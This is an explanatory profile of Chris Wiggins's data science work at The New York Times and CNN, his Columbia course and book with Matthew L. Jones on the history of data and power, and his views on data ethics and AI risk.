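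Facebook posts that Blossom recommended got 120 per cent more clicks on average than other posts, and their median was about 380 per cent higher. The two figures differ because clicks were spread more unevenly among the other posts, where a few big successes pulled the average far above the median. Neither figure measures the effect of using Blossom, because this was not a randomised experiment and a tool that is good at spotting popular stories will recommend posts that would have done well anyway. Editors may also have posted some of the other stories because they were important, regardless of the traffic they expected.

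### Why prescription needs experiments

In his slides for *data science @ The New York Times*, Wiggins called the difference between observation and intervention "critical". Suppose that subscribers who receive a newsletter rarely cancel. The newsletter may keep them loyal, or loyal readers may be more likely to sign up for it. A predictive model works equally well either way, but sending everyone the newsletter helps only if it keeps readers loyal.

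The Times ran such an experiment on its paywall, which limits how much people can read without subscribing. The team randomly varied how often readers saw requests to subscribe. More requests brought more subscriptions but fewer page views, according to *Reading Readers*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The team used machine learning to build Dynamic Meter, a system that sets how many free articles each reader gets before a request appears.

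An experiment can measure this trade-off, but people still have to decide how many page views a new subscription is worth. According to the conference organiser UXDX's summary of a later talk, also titled *Data Science at The New York Times*, Wiggins said managers set the balance with a single dial. They chose its position for the month in what he called "knob meetings".

The Times built a tool to find potential subscribers on social media without using their browsing history. Wiggins said that it saved 6 per cent of the company's total marketing spending by cutting payments to social platforms and advertising-technology firms. Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading* cites the news site Axios for this figure.

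### How the Times used contextual bandits

An ordinary A/B test shows two versions of something to randomly chosen groups for a fixed period and then picks the winner. Until the test ends, half the readers get the worse version, and by then a news story may be out of date. A multi-armed bandit, named after a row of slot machines with unknown payouts, adjusts as it runs, showing the more successful options more often but still trying the others in case they prove better.

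The Times's version estimated each story's click-through rate, the share of showings that led to a click. Suppose the Times has shown story A 10,000 times and readers have clicked on it 500 times. Its true rate is almost certainly close to 5 per cent. Story B has had 4 clicks from 100 showings, so its rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 10 per cent. For each visitor, the algorithm draws a random rate from each story's plausible range, favouring the likelier values, and shows the story with the higher rate. It will show B roughly four times in ten. If B is less popular than A, further showings will narrow B's range and the algorithm will show it less and less often.

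This method dates from 1933, and Wiggins called it his team's favourite. He noted with some pleasure that when researchers at Yahoo compared it with their own newer algorithm in 2011, the older method performed better.

A contextual bandit also takes the reader into account. In the 2019 talk *Algorithmic Recommendations at The New York Times*, Coenen, a data scientist on the team, described two versions. One estimated how popular each story was in each of seven US and six international regions, which suited coverage of the 2018 midterm elections because many contests were local. The other used the share of a person's past reading that came from each section of the paper. The model retrained on new clicks every 15 minutes and chose only from pools of stories that editors had selected.

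Coenen's team compared the simplest bandit, which ignored context, with the editors' ordering and a random one, and reported that the bandit got more clicks. This was partly because it kept showing older stories that people still wanted to read, whereas editors tended to replace them. The regional version did slightly better still and recommended a wider range of stories.

Algorithms helped arrange nearly half of the Times's home page by October 2024, according to Nieman Lab's *How The New York Times incorporates editorial judgment in algorithms* (2024), an article by the data scientist Zhen Yang to which Wiggins contributed. In spring 2024, the Times permanently switched a module of feature articles near the top of the page to an algorithm. Editors then made a third fewer daily updates to the module, and engagement rose, though the article does not give the amount.

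### What should algorithms decide in a newsroom?

Wiggins says a newsroom should be "data-informed" but not "data-driven", a distinction he drew about Blossom in 2015 and again in his 2021 talk to INFORMS. Publishers of viral content were using figures on popular posts to order more of the same. In his early years at the Times, his team also knew how each article performed, but deliberately kept this from influencing editorial planning, according to the NYU Center for Data Science. He wanted data science to pay for traditional journalism without changing how journalists did it.

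He was happy to let an algorithm make choices that an editor could make for one story but would not want to make for hundreds. His example was whether an election story would interest readers only in Ohio or also in Alabama. Editors still decided which stories were eligible, agreed on the measure of success and set the rules. Wiggins wanted them to be able to do all this without waiting for a data scientist, which mattered when news moved fast, as it did after the death of Queen Elizabeth II.

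This division of labour became harder to maintain as algorithms took over more of the home page. The algorithms could affect what people read even though they didn't choose what journalists wrote, and the newsroom worried that few readers would see less popular stories. The Times responded by guaranteeing each story a minimum number of appearances before the algorithm took control. Higher minimums can reduce overall engagement, so editors and data scientists had to agree on how much engagement to give up. Editors could also pin an important story to the top for everyone, or boost it temporarily.

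Journalists also complained that they could not tell whether their own stories were on the page. The algorithm moved articles down once a person had read them, and journalists had already read their own. The team built a browser extension that let editors see every story in each module and preview the different versions.

Choosing what to measure is a deeper problem. Clicks arrive within minutes, but it takes months to learn whether a reader stays subscribed, and by then both the product and its readers may have changed. A bandit that retrains every 15 minutes has to rely on clicks. Wiggins acknowledged the difficulty and recommended continual experiments and explicit trade-offs instead of trusting one perfect metric. His team also tried to estimate the importance of stories from how prominently editors had displayed them, then checked the resulting rankings with the editors.

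### CNN and Columbia College

In April 2026, Wiggins became CNN's head of machine learning and AI science, a new post. He oversees a team of engineers and data scientists who work to increase advertising and subscription revenue, personalise what users see and give editors better data tools, according to Columbia University. He had much the same aims at the Times, but CNN is newer to selling subscriptions. It has put much of its website behind a paywall since 2024, according to TheWrap's *CNN Promotes Alex MacCallum to Chief Operating Officer*. MacCallum was previously the Times editor whose discussions with the data team led to Blossom. Columbia's announcement describes Wiggins's goals at CNN but does not mention any particular product he has built there.

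In a November 2026 podcast from Columbia Engineering (2026), he discussed his sabbatical at the Times and the problem of predicting what readers will do.

Wiggins also began advising the dean of Columbia College on AI strategy in the spring of 2026. His job is to help the college develop an approach to AI that takes account of students, staff, alumni and teachers, especially those who teach the Core Curriculum, the seminars that all its undergraduates take. Wiggins told Columbia College that these groups want to be heard and to reach a consensus. He thinks the college should first agree on its mission and then decide individual cases, which may differ between departments and from year to year.

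He finds AI very efficient for writing code, at least for problems that people have solved and documented many times. But he says students soon discover that a tool good at one task may be bad at another. His main concern is that learning requires effort, which AI products are marketed as removing. He thinks the purpose of an essay is "for the writing to change the writer", though a student may think it is to produce a document. He therefore wants teachers to design assignments that do not reward students for avoiding the work. He sees a particular risk in seminars, where students are supposed to struggle with difficult ideas together, because AI spares them the struggle and using it on a device takes them away from the group.

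## What has he argued with Matthew L. Jones about data, power and ethics?

Matthew L. Jones is a historian of science and technology who moved from Columbia to Princeton in 2023. He and Wiggins argue that new ways of using data have repeatedly changed who holds power, and that the present arrangement was not inevitable. They developed the argument in a Columbia course, "Data: Past, Present, and Future", and published it in the 2023 book *How Data Happened*.

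### A history course with Python

The course came out of a dinner with students at Jones's home in a Columbia residence hall. About half the students were engineers, and the conversation moved between the history of data, the technology and its effects on society. Wiggins told the software company Alation in an interview from about October 2024 that the students said it could be a class. He and Jones planned to teach only the history of data science, but their students pushed them to ask how data came to shape so much of ordinary life.

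Jones had studied data science, computer law and privacy law on a fellowship from 2012 to 2015, according to Columbia News' *Collaboratory@Columbia to Embed Data Literacy Throughout Curriculum* (2017). The first class, in spring 2017, had 19 students, more than half of them computer science majors. Jones and Wiggins wanted a more varied group, and the course required no programming experience. They taught it together until Jones left. Wiggins taught it with Madi Whitman in spring 2024, and Columbia did not offer it the following spring, according to the *Course page for 2017–2024*.

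Students read historical texts and worked through Python notebooks, which combine explanations with code that students can run and change. The labs covered descriptive, predictive and prescriptive modelling, the same division Wiggins used at the Times, according to Columbia University's *Spring 2019* (2019). *Data*, from Columbia's Center for Science and Society, explains that the course taught each technique together with the political controversies it came from.

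One week dealt with Francis Galton, the Victorian scientist who coined the word "eugenics" and developed the statistical methods of correlation and regression. Galton studied how children resemble their parents. If parents who are 9 centimetres taller than average have children who are, on average, 6 centimetres taller, a line through the data has a slope of two thirds. The line predicts children's height from their parents' height. Wiggins describes machine learning as an extension of this line-fitting, which with enough data can predict the next word of a sentence.

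In the notes for *Lecture 5*, Wiggins (2019) assigned an 1877 lecture by Galton, a chapter by the historian of statistics Alain Desrosières, and one by the biologist Stephen Jay Gould on the measurement of skulls. Desrosières contrasts the Belgian astronomer Adolphe Quetelet, who was interested in the average person, with Galton, who was interested in how people differed and used the differences to rank them. Gould found that researchers had looked for body measurements that produced the racial ranking they already believed in, which Wiggins calls "scientifically proving one's privilege". Wiggins also writes that a ranking often has no correct answer to check it against, a point he planned to return to when the class reached search engines and university league tables.

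### From statecraft to advertising

*How Data Happened* covers about 250 years. For each new technique, Wiggins and Jones ask who paid for it and how it changed "who could do what, from what and to whom", in the words of their publisher, W. W. Norton.

Wiggins and Jones begin around 1770, when the word "statistics" entered English. It meant the science of running a state and did not imply numbers. Governments had long counted people to tax them and raise armies, but in the early 19th century some writers still ridiculed the idea that a table of people and animals could capture a country's greatness.

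Quetelet applied the mathematics of astronomy to records of births, deaths and crimes. Jones said on the Future Hindsight podcast episode *People Power and AI* (2023) that Quetelet believed he had found a "social physics" and wanted to use it to improve society. Quetelet's work inspired Florence Nightingale, who used data to campaign for the health of British soldiers. But Quetelet also treated the average as an ideal, so that people far from it seemed abnormal, a criticism Ben Tarnoff discusses in his review for The Nation, *How Everything Became Data* (2023). Galton went further and used data to seek a scientific basis for racial hierarchy.

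Other methods came from business. The brewer Guinness hired scientists to find out which processes made the best or cheapest beer. One of them, William Gosset, developed what is now called the t-test, which compares the difference between two averages with the difference that chance alone might produce. The statisticians Ronald Fisher and Jerzy Neyman later disagreed about the purpose of such tests. As Wiggins tells it, Fisher wanted to know what was true, while Neyman thought that people ultimately use data to decide what to do.

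The Second World War divides the book's first part from its second. British codebreakers at Bletchley Park built on the work of three Polish mathematicians and filled rooms with machines that tested possible settings of the German Enigma machine. Wiggins told Alation that the codebreakers relied more on engineering and rules of thumb than on academic statistics. Managers assigned the work by sex, regardless of talent. By 1955, the US National Security Agency had more than 2,000 listening positions, which produced 37 tons of intercepted messages a month. The technology to store and process that much material did not exist, so the agency paid companies to develop it.

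Businesses took up computers in the 1960s and soon held records on millions of Americans. Meanwhile, most researchers in artificial intelligence were trying to write down the rules by which experts think. In a 1983 essay, the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon asked why machines should learn at all if people could program that knowledge directly. Wiggins is not sure that this view was wrong at the time, because researchers did not yet have the web or enough computing power. Once they had both, learning from data worked far better. Jones stresses that much of this data records human choices. For example, a program that helps to decide criminal sentences often learns from sentences people passed in earlier cases.

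The last step was to pay for online services with advertising. Advertising companies had to persuade marketers that detailed personal data made ad space more valuable, Wiggins told Future Hindsight, and the companies' algorithms learned to select whatever kept people watching or clicking. His notes for the course, *Lecture 14* (Wiggins, 2018), trace the idea that "you are the product" to *Television Delivers People*, a 1973 video by Richard Serra and Carlota Fay Schoolman.

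### An insurer and a privacy law

Tarnoff recounts two cases from the book that show how Wiggins and Jones connect data with power. In the late 19th century, the Prudential insurance company hired the statistician Frederick Hoffman. He observed that Black Americans died younger than white Americans and concluded that Black Americans were biologically inferior, so he argued that Prudential should charge them more for life insurance or refuse to insure them.

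Hoffman's conclusion that Black customers were a bad risk helped produce the evidence for it. When a Black breadwinner died uninsured, the family lost its income, and such poverty shortened lives. Later death rates seemed to confirm his conclusion. Insurance can't explain the whole gap in death rates, which existed before Hoffman analysed it. But the case shows that accurate death rates can be wrongly explained, and that a policy based on the wrong explanation can make the rates worse.

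In the second case, Congress nearly gave Americans control over data that companies held about them. In 1974, after Watergate, Senator Sam Ervin introduced a bill that would have given every citizen the right to control their personal data in both government and corporate databases. Members of Congress debated privacy and the harm that automated decisions might do, especially to people with little power.

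The bill had support from both parties, but businesses opposed it. One credit card company warned that restricting the flow of information would raise costs for industry and consumers. Congress narrowed the bill, and the Privacy Act of 1974 applied only to the federal government. Later laws restricted some corporate uses of data, such as health companies' use of patients' records, but not most of them.

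Wiggins and Jones consider this a missed opportunity. They write that the free use of personal data afterwards came to seem "a natural state of affairs". Jones gave Future Hindsight a smaller example, the decision to design web browsers so that people had to opt out of tracking. This seemingly technical choice meant that everyone who never changed the setting was tracked.

### Why principles need power

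Wiggins and Jones begin their discussion of ethics with medical research. In the Tuskegee study, US government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades to observe the disease. Congress responded with the National Research Act of 1974, which led to the Belmont Report and its three principles. Respect for persons requires informed consent and protection for people less able to decide for themselves. Beneficence means avoiding harm and assessing risks. Justice requires a fair distribution of the burdens and benefits of research.

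The principles can conflict. In 2014, Facebook researchers published an experiment in which they had manipulated users' moods. One might defend it under beneficence if the knowledge gained outweighed a small harm, but critics objected that the users had not knowingly agreed to take part. *A Conversation about Tech Ethics* (Thomas and Wiggins, 2019) is based on an interview with Wiggins by Rachel Thomas of the education group fast.ai. In it, they note that beneficence can support the view that the ends justify the means, and respect for persons the opposite view. Wiggins values the principles partly because researchers have tested them in practice for decades, whereas "Don't be evil" is too broad to guide anyone.

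He separates defining ethics from designing for it. In a 2018 essay for Columbia's Data Science Institute, he explained how a company can lose sight of its principles while improving its metrics. A product team chooses a key performance indicator because it is easy to measure, and engineers then improve it even if doing so harms users in ways nobody is measuring. His examples were YouTube's pursuit of watch time and a leaked 2016 memo in which a Facebook executive treated anything that connected more people as good.

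Wiggins recommended that a company choose its principles before assessing its key performance indicators (KPIs). "Your KPIs can't conflict with your principles if you don't have principles," he wrote. He added security to the three principles in the Belmont Report, along with respect for law and the public interest, which comes from a later report on computer security research. He said the company should then write down how each KPI relates to the principles, watch what happens to users, partly through interviews and surveys, and change any KPI that conflicts with the principles.

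*Data Science in Context* (2022), which Wiggins wrote with the computer scientists Alfred Spector, Peter Norvig and Jeannette Wing, includes a checklist for deciding whether data science suits a given problem. The checklist covers the data, the method, how much harm the system's mistakes would do, and the system's ethical, legal and social effects.

All this advice works only if companies are willing to follow it. Wiggins was already teaching this in 2018, when his students followed a session on research ethics by studying how investors, customers and governments constrain what companies do with data. In 2023 he told Future Hindsight that the major technology companies had gutted their AI ethics teams. He added that Americans had placed legal checks on the government's use of data in the 1960s and 1970s, but had no comparable checks when companies came to hold the power that data gave.

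Wiggins and Jones describe an "unstable" game among corporate, state and people power, an idea Wiggins took from the venture capitalist Bill Janeway. States can regulate companies or take them to court, and sometimes the fear of either is enough. People can vote, withhold their money or data, or refuse to work for a company. Companies can also restrain each other, as when Apple revoked Google's and Facebook's developer certificates after they broke its privacy rules. Wiggins includes the press among the companies that can restrain others, because its reporting influences voters, customers and officials.

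In 2019 he put particular hope in engineers and data scientists. They were in high demand, and he thought they did not realise how much power they had. Employees at Google, Microsoft and Amazon had recently protested against military and police contracts. But this power depends on the job market. In 2024 Wiggins suggested that companies might hesitate to hire software engineers because managers did not know what AI would be able to do. That would make it riskier for engineers to refuse work.

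Jones puts more emphasis on coalitions and local government. To limit government surveillance, civil rights groups have sometimes worked with companies whose values they did not share, and activists have contested facial recognition city by city. He rejects the common claim that a new technology determines how the law must change. He gives the example that a city can adopt the car without building a highway through the Bronx.

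### What reviewers thought

Reviewers liked the book's range and its emphasis on choice. In *The Data Delusion* (2023), a review for The New Yorker, the historian Jill Lepore found it "pretty fascinating if also pretty math-y". Publishers Weekly called it an "edifying chronicle". The blog Gnawing the Past (2023) praised Wiggins and Jones for showing that people have more choices than they think. The book is also on the sample reading list for a Princeton course, *Data and Culture* (2025).

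Tarnoff wrote the most detailed criticism. He admired the clear explanations, the frank treatment of racism in statistics, and the sober tone about technology. But he thought the chapters still read like separate lectures, with too little connecting the history of statistics to the history of computing. He wanted the book to explore, for example, how Galton's methods became part of today's automated systems that reinforce racial inequality.

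Tarnoff agrees with Wiggins and Jones that people made choices, but his larger objection is that capitalism and empire limited which choices they could make. He argues that a history that neglects those limits may lead readers to underestimate how much they would have to change. Wiggins and Jones recommend regulation, stronger antitrust enforcement and activism by technology workers. Tarnoff thinks these measures would rebalance power within the existing social order, but that the order itself may be the problem.

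The fate of Ervin's bill partly supports his argument, since companies with a stake in personal data helped to defeat its corporate provisions and are richer now. But Congress did restrict the federal government's use of data under the same economic system, so reform was possible. Several months before the review, Wiggins himself told Future Hindsight that dismantling the power of the few companies that advertising supports would take a long time.

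### Can an insider criticise the attention economy?

Wiggins criticises online advertising, but part of his job has been to help media companies sell it. His group at the Times built the advertising tool Readerscope, and his team at CNN aims, among other things, to raise advertising revenue.

He presents subscriptions as one alternative to advertising. He told Future Hindsight that people who insist information must be free are in effect consenting to surveillance. He cited the Times's paywall, which many clever people had called ridiculous in 2011. The paywall is good evidence that a large news organisation can rely less on advertisers, though the example also favours his then employer's business model. Subscriptions don't end the collection of personal data, either. The Times used subscribers' behaviour to predict who would cancel, and tracked reading to decide when to ask for payment.

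The Times adopted some of the safeguards Wiggins recommends. Thomas and Wiggins report that it had a committee on the responsible use of data and standard procedures for deleting data and protecting personal information. For example, a team that needs only total page views does not have to keep readers' identities. In his 2018 essay, he also suggested that a platform could maximise one measure while protecting another, such as the variety of information people see. The Times later did something similar on its home page by guaranteeing each story a minimum number of appearances.

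His job gives him direct knowledge of how companies choose what to measure, and it does not make his criticism of advertising wrong. But his argument applies to news publishers as well as to Facebook and YouTube. If companies need outside checks, as he argues, the Times's internal rules are not enough to show whether it used its readers' data well.

### Generative AI and catastrophic risk

Columbia University's *What's the History Behind AI?* (2024) reports that Wiggins lectured on the book at Northeastern University in 2024, with the end of its subtitle changed from "the Age of Algorithms" to "the Age of AI". He told Alation that progress in AI had come mostly from more data, computing power and money, with fewer new ideas than one might expect, which he found humbling. He also mentioned the environmental harm of large models, which researchers had been writing about for years.

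Generative AI lets software developers use models that others have trained. It can also turn a text or an image into an embedding, a long list of numbers that other programs can analyse. In Wiggins's earlier work in biology, much of the skill lay in choosing which features of the data to give the model, such as the small patterns his team counted in protein networks. Embeddings save that effort, but their numbers have no obvious meaning, so it is hard to learn why the model's predictions work.

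Wiggins argues that human judgement still shapes chatbots trained on raw text. Companies improve them by asking people to compare answers, usually by interpreting a list of rules that someone else wrote. He wants students to notice such subjective choices when people present a result as objective because it contains numbers.

Wiggins said in May 2023 that AI was unlikely to dominate humans "in our lifetime", because humans create, deploy and maintain it. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had just left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Wiggins thought it more useful to focus on existing harms: algorithms that worsen inequality, and automated decisions that people cannot understand or challenge, even when governments make them. He added that these problems might not seem large to famous scientists or chief executives.

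In 2024 Wiggins was still "not bullish on the singularity arriving anytime soon", by which he meant an all-knowing, autonomous AI, but he declined to bet on when one might arrive. He described AI's abilities as jagged, much better than people expect at some tasks and much worse at others, and said this had been true for decades.

His argument from human control is a weak answer to Hinton, who feared that people might lose control of systems they had built. Jaggedness is a better reason to doubt short timelines, though a system could be dangerous without being good at everything. The case for attending to present harms does not depend on either argument. Jones agreed that the public often discussed the wrong dangers, and that critics who had worked on concrete harms for nearly a decade had received too little credit. But he thought the debate would be richer if it included both kinds of criticism.
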